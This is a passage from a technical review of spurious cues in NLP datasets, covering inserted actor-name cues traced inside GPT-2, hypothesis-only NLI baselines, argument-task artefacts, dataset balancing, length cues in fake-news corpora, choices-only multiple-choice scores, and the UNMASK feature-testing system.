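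Concept correlation seems the most realistic of the seven. The added passages come from real beer reviews, and someone who enjoys a beer's aroma will presumably often enjoy its palate too. The two halves describe different beers, but a model could seldom detect this.

### Actors' names

Film reviews often mention actors, so an actor's name fits naturally as a cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a program to find actors' names in IMDB film reviews and replaced some of them, putting one arbitrarily chosen actor in positive training reviews and another of the same gender in negative ones. They shortened the reviews to two sentences around the names and trained GPT-2 to classify them.

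They used the two actors in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%. For testing, they gave each review three versions, with the original actor and with each of the chosen ones. Average accuracy over four training runs was:

| Review | Actor from positive reviews | Original actor | Actor from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

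A misleading actor reduced accuracy by an average of 33 points. When the chosen actors appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 got every review with a misleading actor wrong.

Unlike the username cue, the actors' names were rare in the training data but still very effective, which shows that the MCC can be misleading. If 36 of the 12,431 positive reviews mention the actor and no negative review does, the MCC between the name and the label is only 0.04. In a sample of 1,000 texts, a value that small would look like chance. An MCC near zero can mean that a common feature is useless, or that a rare one is useful in the few texts where it appears. Distinguishing the two also requires checking the labels of only the texts with the feature.

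Exceptions also weakened this cue but did not eliminate its effect. When each actor appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews (about 25) and 80% of those reviews had the expected label, a misleading actor still lowered performance by about 4 points.

The short excerpts may exaggerate the effect. GPT-2 averaged 77% with the original names, whereas the BERT model that Bastings and colleagues trained on full IMDB reviews reached 93.5%. The models differ, but two sentences surely contain less evidence of the reviewer's opinion than a full review, so the name can influence the prediction more. Swapping names also puts actors into films they never made, although GPT-2 may not have learned enough about films for this to affect its predictions.

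### Tracing the name inside GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that respond to the name. They ran the model on a positive review that mentions the "negative" actor, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. They then ran the first version again but replaced one component's output with its output from the neutral version. If this changes the balance between the two labels, the component contributes to the name's effect.

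The components were attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position separately. One attention head near the end of the model had the largest direct effect on the label, and two others had smaller ones. These heads passed on information mainly from the first MLP layer. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that the MLP layers look up features of the actor, which the heads then use to push the answer towards "positive" or "negative".

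They call this a premature decision. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at an actor's name can't depend on anything later in the review. A head that uses that position to classify the review therefore misses the rest of the sentence, such as a remark that the film was boring.

Inserting only these components' outputs from a run with the "negative" actor's name into a run with a neutral name reproduced a little over half of the actor's effect on positive reviews and about 69% of it on negative ones. The circuit is therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

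Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by a misleading actor's name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than 1 point. Most of the remaining drop was in negative reviews with the "positive" actor, where accuracy was still 11.3 points lower than with the original names. The researchers also used the finding to build a salience method that scores each word by how much the relevant heads take from it. The method separated the chosen actors from random names about as well as LIME did, with a wider margin between the scores, and it needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. They haven't tested whether GPT-2 processes other kinds of cue in the same way.

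### Cues in the model's own answers

Unlike the cues so far, which are in the text that a model reads, those of Shuieh and colleagues are in the answers that Llama models learn to write. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with DPO and KTO, which also use bad answers and train the model to prefer the good ones. The table gives average accuracy for the three model sizes when 10% and 90% of the training examples had each pattern.

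| Task | Pattern in the good answers | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Questions about a passage | Contain a certain word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Questions about a passage | Come from late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Always say "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
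| Arithmetic problems | Contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Arithmetic problems | Are numbers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |

The dates and words had little effect. Training models to output "no answer" gave by far the worst result, but this is hardly a spurious cue, because a model that has learned to give no answer will fail on answerable questions even if the test contains no misleading feature.

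The models may have learned the date pattern, because Shuieh and colleagues scored only whether answers were correct, and adding needless dates to a correct answer doesn't lower that score. Counting the dates in the answers would have shown whether the models had learned it. It's also unclear how spurious the dates were. One of their examples asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so the good answer needs a date.

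### Comparing drops from different tests

BERT's 71.2-point gap with "honestly" in the emotion texts is not directly comparable to the 36.4 points that GPT-3 lost with the username cue. Zhou and colleagues tested one BERT model on two test sets. The cue raised its score on one set and lowered it on the other. Ludan and colleagues instead compared two GPT-3 models on one unskewed test set.

GPT-3 followed the username rule on nearly every post, so its gap would have been almost 100 points by Zhou and colleagues' measure.

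More generally, suppose a task has two equally common labels. Let *A* be a model's accuracy when the cue points to the right label, *C* its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one, and *N* its accuracy when the cue is absent. The actor experiment gives averages of *A* = 92.1%, *N* = 77.0% and *C* = 43.9%, from which one can calculate three different drops for the same models:

| Comparison | Formula | Drop |
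|---|---|---|
| Helpful cue and misleading cue | *A* − *C* | 48.2 points |
| Original text and misleading cue | *N* − *C* | 33.1 points |
| Helpful cue and randomly assigned cue | (*A* − *C*)/2 | 24.1 points |

The first row corresponds to Zhou and colleagues' anti-test sets, and the second is reported by Eshuijs and colleagues. The third is the two-label version of the comparison in *A Generative Approach*, which gives each test example a random token.

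An unskewed test set can also hide a model's reliance on an inserted cue, because the cue may hardly occur in it. GPT-2 scored 77.0% on film reviews with their original actors, but a misleading name lowered its score by 33 points. Usernames occur naturally in unskewed SBIC posts, so testing on those posts did reveal GPT-3's reliance on them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested BERT on unmodified texts after training it with "honestly":

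| Dataset | Skewed test set | Unmodified test set | Anti-test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 63.4% | 54.0% | 36.4% |
| Emotions | 91.4% | 88.8% | 20.3% |

The cue reduced accuracy on the unmodified texts more in Yelp (by 9.4 points) than in the emotion data (by 2.6), but on the anti-test sets it did far more harm in the emotion data. How common each label is may be part of the reason. Few unmodified texts contain "honestly", and in training its absence was associated with one star in Yelp and with "neutral" in the emotion data. Only a fifth of the Yelp reviews have one star, but neutral texts seem to be the largest group in the emotion data, so the absence of "honestly" would usually have pointed to the right label there.

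These results can't settle whether inserted cues affect models more than filtered ones. Testing that would require training the same model on both kinds of cue, at the same strength and frequency, and reporting *A*, *C* and *N* separately for each.

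## Cues found in benchmarks as released

Researchers have also looked for cues in published datasets without altering them, by counting features or training partial-input baselines.

### Guessing the label from half the input

In 2018, two teams separately trained models on NLI hypotheses without the premises. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs a text contains. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets:

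| Dataset | Examples | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | Crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | Crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Word substitution | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Text-generating programs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
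| SICK | 10,000 | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | Simplified image captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | Adjectives added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | Pronouns replaced with nouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Poliak and colleagues see no clear trend based on how the datasets were constructed. Still, SNLI has the largest gain by far, and MultiNLI's is nearly as large as SPR's.

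Hypotheses in SPR state, for example, that some participant in an event was sentient. Readers don't need the premise to know that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't, so Poliak and colleagues treat this as world knowledge rather than a flaw of the same kind as SNLI's. It is still awkward for a dataset meant to test inference from a premise, because the model that ignored the premise beat the best published score of 80.6%.

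In FN+, the cue seems to be grammar. A program made the false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, which often produced broken sentences. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses for each combination of correct label and prediction, and counted how many were grammatical:

| Correct label | Model answered "entailed" | Model answered "not entailed" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 88% | 68% |
| Not entailed | 38% | 20% |

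Entailed hypotheses were grammatical much more often than non-entailed ones, so whether a hypothesis is grammatical predicts its label. Among hypotheses with the same correct label, those the model classified as entailed were also grammatical more often, by 18 to 20 percentage points. This suggests that the model used grammaticality or something correlated with it.

### How the instructions produced the cues

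Gururangan and colleagues trace several of SNLI's artefacts to the example in the workers' instructions. The example's premise is that two dogs are running through a field. The entailed sentence is that there are animals outdoors, the neutral one is that puppies are running to catch a stick, and the contradictory one is that the pets are sitting on a couch.

Workers seem to have imitated all three. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Neutral hypotheses often add a cause or purpose. Workers often contradicted a caption by writing that somebody was asleep, which rules out almost any activity, or by replacing a dog with a cat. Of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues list as signs of contradiction, three are about sleeping and four ("nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") indicate that someone or something is absent.

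These habits also affected length. The easiest way to write a true sentence is to delete words from the caption, and 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A neutral hypothesis has to add information, and the median one has 9 words, whereas 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on NLI data written by three language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses may share cues that differ from those in SNLI.

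### Did the cues inflate SNLI scores?

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy examples, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard examples, which it got wrong. They tested three of the best NLI models of the time. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones.

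The gap is large, but it probably overstates how much DIIN relies on cues. The hard examples are the ones fastText got wrong, so whatever fastText had learned leads to the wrong answer on all of them. DIIN got 72.7% of them right, which it could not have done by following the same cues. Some of the hard examples may also be ambiguous. DIIN's accuracy without help from cues is therefore probably between 72.7% and 86.5%.

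Training only on hard examples isn't an obvious remedy either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new cue.

SNLI still has the same texts, labels and artefacts. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact model related to BERT, on SNLI. The model scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, where chance is 33.3%.

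The 61.6% hypothesis-only accuracy is lower than what simpler models reached in 2018, so it understates how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Any partial-input score is only a lower bound on how predictive that part of the input is. Román Jaimes also argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% likely comes from spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. A model could reach 60% by comparing the two sentences, and the examples it gets right could differ from those the hypothesis-only model gets right.

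### The argument test that BERT seemed to pass

The evidence of an inflated score is stronger for the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. The model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two "warrants" connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

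Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT 20 times on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. The best run scored 77%, three points below people without training. But BERT reached 71% when it saw only the two candidate warrants, without the reason and claim that the correct warrant is supposed to connect.

The most useful single cue was "not". It appears in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples, and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. A model that picks it whenever possible and otherwise guesses would get

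0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57%

of the whole dataset right. In the test set, though, the warrant with "not" is correct only 52% of the time, which brings the rule down to about 51.5%. BERT's 71% must therefore come mostly from other cues, and Niven and Kao did find several, such as "is", "do" and "are".

The paper accounts for the other six points by adding two gains over the warrants-only score, one of four points when BERT is also given the reason and one of two points when it is also given the claim. This sum isn't convincing because it uses the best of 20 runs for each input. The median score fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added.

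Their other experiment, which is much better, added a copy of each test example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the warrant that connects the reason to the claim becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers, so a model that uses only the warrants must score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, scored 53% in its best run and about 50% on average.

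Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This may be slightly too strong, because a model that could follow arguments but overlooked a "not" in the claim would also fail this test. Either way, BERT's score of 77% on the original test set was not evidence that it could follow an argument.

### A statistical test for single words

These studies picked out telltale words using somewhat arbitrary cutoffs for how rare a word could be. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a more principled test in *Competency Problems*. They start from the strong assumption that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. If there are three labels, each should make up a third of the examples that contain a given word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

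One example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It is more common in positive reviews, so a company that wants to sort reviews has good reason to use it. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a test of understanding shouldn't reward a model for spotting the word.

To test a word, let *n* be the number of times it occurs, *p̂* the share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and *p*₀ the share expected if the word carries no information. Then

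*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

which is the deviation from *p*₀ in standard errors. For SNLI, *p*₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold to avoid flagging words by chance. It works out at a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times crosses it if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough.

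The calculation works for phrases too. Román Jaimes counted the word pairs in SNLI's training data, and "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. This gives

*z* = (1 − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3)/1,784) = 0.667 / 0.0112 ≈ 60

The same formula gives the other values here:

| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 60 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 33 |
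| is no | 524 | 94% | 29 |

The phrase "in the" has a higher *z* than "is no", although it predicts the label far less well. The statistic measures how sure one can be that a correlation exists, so a very common phrase can have a high *z* even when its correlation with the label is weak. Judging how much a cue could help a model requires *p̂* and *n* separately.

Gardner and colleagues also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a task has two labels, and a worker who writes a negative example containing "amazing" discards it with probability *r* and starts again. The share of positive examples among those with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − *r*). If the worker discards one in ten, this share is 52.6%, no matter how many examples the worker writes. With a threshold of 5, the test would flag the word after about 9,000 occurrences. Large datasets will therefore have more detectable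 artefacts than small ones, even if the workers are equally biased.

Weak cues of this sort may still affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest *z* for each label with the 50 lowest. The model's confidence in the label was higher for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They admit that a one-word input is very unnatural, so the model might treat the same words differently in a sentence.

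The assumption that a strong correlation between a simple feature and the label is an artefact doesn't hold for every language task. Gardner and colleagues tested whether a verb and preposition predict what a prepositional phrase attaches to. With "ate with", the phrase can attach to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". But they concede that some strongly correlated pairs aren't artefacts. "Of" can hardly ever attach to "have" in modern English, so the pair "have of" predicts the answer because of a rule that speakers follow.

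### The case against balancing everything

If single-word correlations are the problem, one could add or remove examples until every word is equally common under every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that this removes too little, and that going further removes too much. They use a tiny training set for judging sentiment:

| Text | Label |
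|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, but then "very good" would be negative as often as positive, and no model could learn anything from the data. Balancing every combination of words in longer texts has the same result.

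Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that we should want to balance a dataset until no spurious correlations remain, even if it's possible to do so and still leave enough to learn from. Texts leave so much unsaid that readers constantly rely on what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model that has never learned such defaults will understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, and accept that balancing can remove some harmful cues and help models generalize.

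The argument is much stronger for training data than for test data. 

A model that has learned elsewhere that "amazing" is usually praise will not forget it because a test set contains as many sarcastic uses as sincere ones. But the model can no longer score well on that test by relying on this association alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue about training sets, and they recommend small training sets and large test sets, so the disagreement over benchmarks is narrower than it first appears.

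### Length in fake-news and sarcasm datasets

Cues can also come from the sources of a dataset's texts. Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, has about 5,000 real articles that average 35 words and about 5,000 fake ones that average 117. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, attributes the difference to the real articles being brief news dispatches and the fake ones being long opinion pieces from misinformation sites. In Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words.

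Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on one dataset at a time and tested it on another dataset for the same task:

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu fake news | Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 50.1% | 95.3% |
| Urdu fake news | Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% | 92.9% |
| English fake news | WELFake | ISOT | 50.0% | 100% |
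| English fake news | ISOT | WELFake | 50.1% | 98.8% |
| Sarcasm | Sarcasm Corpus V2 | TweetEval | 64.0% | 68.5% |

The model trained on Ax-to-Grind called 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles fake. (Haroon gives its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, as 0.005. With half the answers right, it should be about 0.34, and 0.005 looks like the score for real articles alone.)

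According to Haroon, the model learned to label long articles as fake, and nearly every Notri-Fact article is long by Ax-to-Grind's standards. One result seems to contradict this: cutting all the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words, in both training and testing, lowered F1 only from 0.929 to 0.922. But half of the articles have at most 39 tokens, so a minority of very long fakes must account for much of the difference in average length between fake and real articles. Length could therefore matter little within Ax-to-Grind and still cause errors on a dataset full of long articles. The 50-word cap also leaves some of the cue in place, because many real articles are shorter than that. A more direct test would be to cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words and see whether the model then labels them real.

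Length is a less plausible explanation for the English results. WELFake's fake articles are longer on average (893 words against 679), but the model receives only the first 256 tokens, so most articles of both kinds would be cut to the same length. The publisher is a more plausible explanation, since all of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters and even a simple word-counting classifier gets a perfect score on that dataset.

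The sarcasm model did fairly well on tweets, scoring 4.5 points below a model trained on them. Haroon gives contradictory accounts of the reverse test, describing repeated runs in which the model gave nearly every post the same label but also saying that a technical error prevented the experiment.

Haroon recommends that dataset builders publish the average article length for each label, sample articles so that lengths match across labels, and report accuracy on a second dataset. Comparing average lengths is easy and would have revealed the imbalance in Ax-to-Grind. A poor score on a second dataset is harder to interpret, because the datasets may also differ in topic, period and what their annotators counted as fake.

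### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Researchers now test language models on many benchmarks without first training them on thousands of the benchmark's own examples, from which they could learn its artefacts. The models can still often pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from ARC (science questions), MMLU and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), after 5 to 25 examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline.

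A likely reason is that people wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. Filtering during construction was meant to prevent easy guessing by removing items that a model could solve easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite HellaSwag as an example of how little such filtering achieves in the long run, since the best accuracy with the full input rose from 47% at the dataset's release to 93% by 2021.

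More recent choices-only scores are higher still. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites a result of up to 70% on HellaSwag. It also reports 51% on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, when the model sees neither the image nor the question. MMMU Pro has ten options per question, so random guessing would get about 10%.

Balepur and colleagues tested several explanations, including that the models had memorized the test. They gave the models each question with four identical copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options at all, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy exceeded the baseline only once, and only slightly. This makes exact memorization unlikely, but a model could still have memorized an answer's wording without its letter.

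Another possibility is that some options look right on their own. In a test of this, the models saw one option at a time and judged whether it was correct. A model that accepted *k* options, including the right one, scored 1/*k* of a point. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have gained something from comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the models scored higher with one option at a time, which fits the idea that the endings themselves reveal the answer.

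A model may also be able to infer the question from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues had the models guess the question and then answer their own guess, which worked about as well as answering from the options directly. In 43 cases on ARC, Llama 2 picked the right answer after writing a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original.

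Reconstructing a question takes considerable knowledge, so it would be odd to call it a shortcut in the same sense as looking for "nobody". Recognizing an absurd ending in HellaSwag is similar, since the benchmark is supposed to test common sense. SPR's sentient campaign raised this problem in 2018.

Later work has moved further from the view that choices-only success always indicates shallow cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compares models with and without step-by-step reasoning in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 combinations when models were given the question, but in only 15 when they were given just the choices. The written reasoning included both simple shortcuts and less objectionable strategies.

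*BenchMarker* (2026) shows that estimates of how much shortcuts inflate benchmark scores depend on which items are compared. Its toolkit has three language models answer each item without the question and flags shortcuts by majority vote. Models scored slightly lower on the flagged items than on the rest. But they scored much higher on items that could be answered from the options by any means than on items that couldn't. Someone who used only the second comparison, which resembles Gururangan and colleagues' easy and hard split, might conclude that shortcuts had inflated the scores considerably, when many of the items answerable from the options may just be easy.

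### What a partial-input baseline can't show

A high partial-input score doesn't establish that a model with the full input uses the same cue. A student who could guess an answer from the options may also know the answer and not need to guess. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* makes this point about its own results. The partial-input baseline is a different model, or the same model with a different prompt, and removing the question may force it to use cues it would otherwise ignore.

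A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of spurious cues, either. Poliak and colleagues' model gained nothing on only the four smallest datasets, which have 10,000 examples or fewer. Within each one, it gave every example the same label, perhaps because it had too little data to learn the cues. SICK is one of the four, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found that negation and word overlap strongly predict its labels.

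Some cues also appear only when parts of the input are combined. In SNLI, hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise are nearly always entailed, but a model that sees only the hypothesis can't detect this. Niven and Kao found the same problem after mirroring their dataset. Models that saw only the warrants necessarily scored 50%, but models that saw the full input did better than chance when they were also trained on mirrored examples. Niven and Kao attribute this to new cues in the combinations of claims and warrants.

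## Testing whether a trained model uses a cue its dataset contains

The UNMASK system automatically searches a dataset for cues and tests whether a model uses them. To test a model, it edits a cue out of a text without changing the right answer. If the model then becomes less confident in the label that the cue predicts, the model was presumably relying on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK to find nine features that BERT used and six that RoBERTa used.

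### How UNMASK finds features

GPT-4o reads 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It has to write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. The negation test, for instance, returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words such as "never", "not" and "don't". (The odds ratio of 2.86 that the paper's introduction gives for "never" is, according to its tables, the figure for this whole list.)

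In the MultiNLI run, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each pattern's code matched its description and sent faulty code back for rewriting. After the program merged near-duplicates, 172 remained.

The program then runs each test on every pair and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a correlation at least as strong if the feature and the label were unrelated. With 172 features and three labels there are 516 such tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 about 26 would pass by chance alone. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure deals with this by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one for which

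*p*ₖ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/516

where *k* is its position in the list. Accepting the results up to that point keeps the expected share of false discoveries among them to 5%. A feature also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and has to pass again on the 30% of pairs that the program held back. UNMASK ranks the survivors by a mixture of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.

Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the ten include the artefacts that earlier researchers had found by hand, such as negation and word overlap. This is a little less impressive because GPT-4o was probably trained on papers about MultiNLI's artefacts.

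### One feature from start to finish

On the held-back pairs, 31.6% of the contradictions have a negation word in the hypothesis, and 53% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. With equally common labels, this means that about 14% of the other pairs have one too, so the odds ratio is

(0.316/0.684) / (0.14/0.86) ≈ 2.8

which agrees with the reported 2.86 apart from rounding.

The next stage is a quick screen of the trained model. It takes pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and checks whether the model labels them as contradictions more often than it does pairs without the word. All ten features, including negation, passed on both BERT and RoBERTa, so the screen eliminated none of them. Passing doesn't prove that the model uses the cue, because the pairs with a negation word may be closer to being contradictions for other reasons.

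GPT-4o edits the cue out. For example, one premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis is that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". In GPT-4o's version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown". A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being given the original label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

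For each accepted edit, UNMASK calculates

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited pair) − *p*(label | original pair)

where the label is the one that the cue predicts. It counts a feature as used if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test gives a *p*-value below 0.01. Over 421 pairs with negation words, BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by an average of 7.9 points, and the *p*-value was about 10⁻⁸.

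The Nepal edit also exposes a weakness in the test. The instructions forbid GPT-4o to replace a cue with an unlisted synonym, but "cannot" is essentially one. The program accepted it because the list has "can't" but not "cannot". A model that has learned to associate negation in general with contradiction could still react to the edited hypothesis, so the test could underestimate how much the model relies on negation.

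### Ten features and two models

| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Mean Δ*p* | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 50% word overlap | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
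| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
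| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The verdicts were the same in all three training runs. The Δ*p* column is in percentage points and appears to be for BERT, since Ravuru and Srivastava report effects of under 3 points for RoBERTa on the three features that only BERT used.

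They take the last row as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true, but this feature is a poor example because its high odds ratio rests on only six of the 1,500 held-back pairs. It occurs in 1.0% of the contradictions, with a precision of 0.83, which works out at five contradictions and one other pair.

The conclusion that neither model uses it is just as shaky. BERT's average drop was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation, but only 27 edited pairs passed the checks, so the *p*-value was 0.113. Ravuru and Srivastava report a power of 0.34, so the test would detect an effect of this size about a third of the time. That figure seems to assume a threshold of 0.05. At the 0.01 they used, the power is closer to 0.15. They argue that the small effect is still consistent with a feature the model doesn't use, but it is also consistent with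 one the model does use, so "not shown to be used" would be a more accurate label.

Edits testing the combination of "there" or a form of "to be" with "no" or "none" clearly affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, whose *t*-statistic was −0.11 over 78 pairs.

### What else could lower the probability

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from a dataset of online comments, and found that 94 kept the original label. For MultiNLI, 45 of 50 did, an error rate of 10%. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect model would lose up to 10 points of average probability without using any cue, which is about the size of most drops in the table.

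This is a worst case, because Ravuru and Srivastava report that the five failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely", and that a lenient reviewer would have accepted all 50. Still, the label errors could explain part of the measured effects.

Some of BERT's drop in confidence could also be due to familiarity with the original pairs. They come from MultiNLI's training data, so BERT had already seen them with their labels and might be less sure about any rewritten version. The paper doesn't report a control that makes edits of similar size but leaves the cue in place. RoBERTa's answers barely change in one row, which suggests that rewriting alone doesn't always lower confidence much.

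The test also can't separate the effects of cues that the same edit removes. The Nepal edit removed four of the ten features at once, and it counts as evidence for each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δ*p* is therefore an upper bound on what any one feature contributes, at least if the edit removed that feature completely.

### When the cue is the real signal

UNMASK's results on film reviews were very different. It selected ten features each from IMDB and SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. All were lists of evaluative words or phrases, such as "stupid" and "terrible" for negative reviews. Eight of the IMDB features and five of the SST-2 features were common enough to test on BERT, and none passed. The average change was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

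Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are what the task is about, not shortcuts. In an appendix, however, they conclude that models "have learned to ignore" these correlations. The two explanations are inconsistent, because if "terrible" is genuine evidence of a bad review, a good model should use it.

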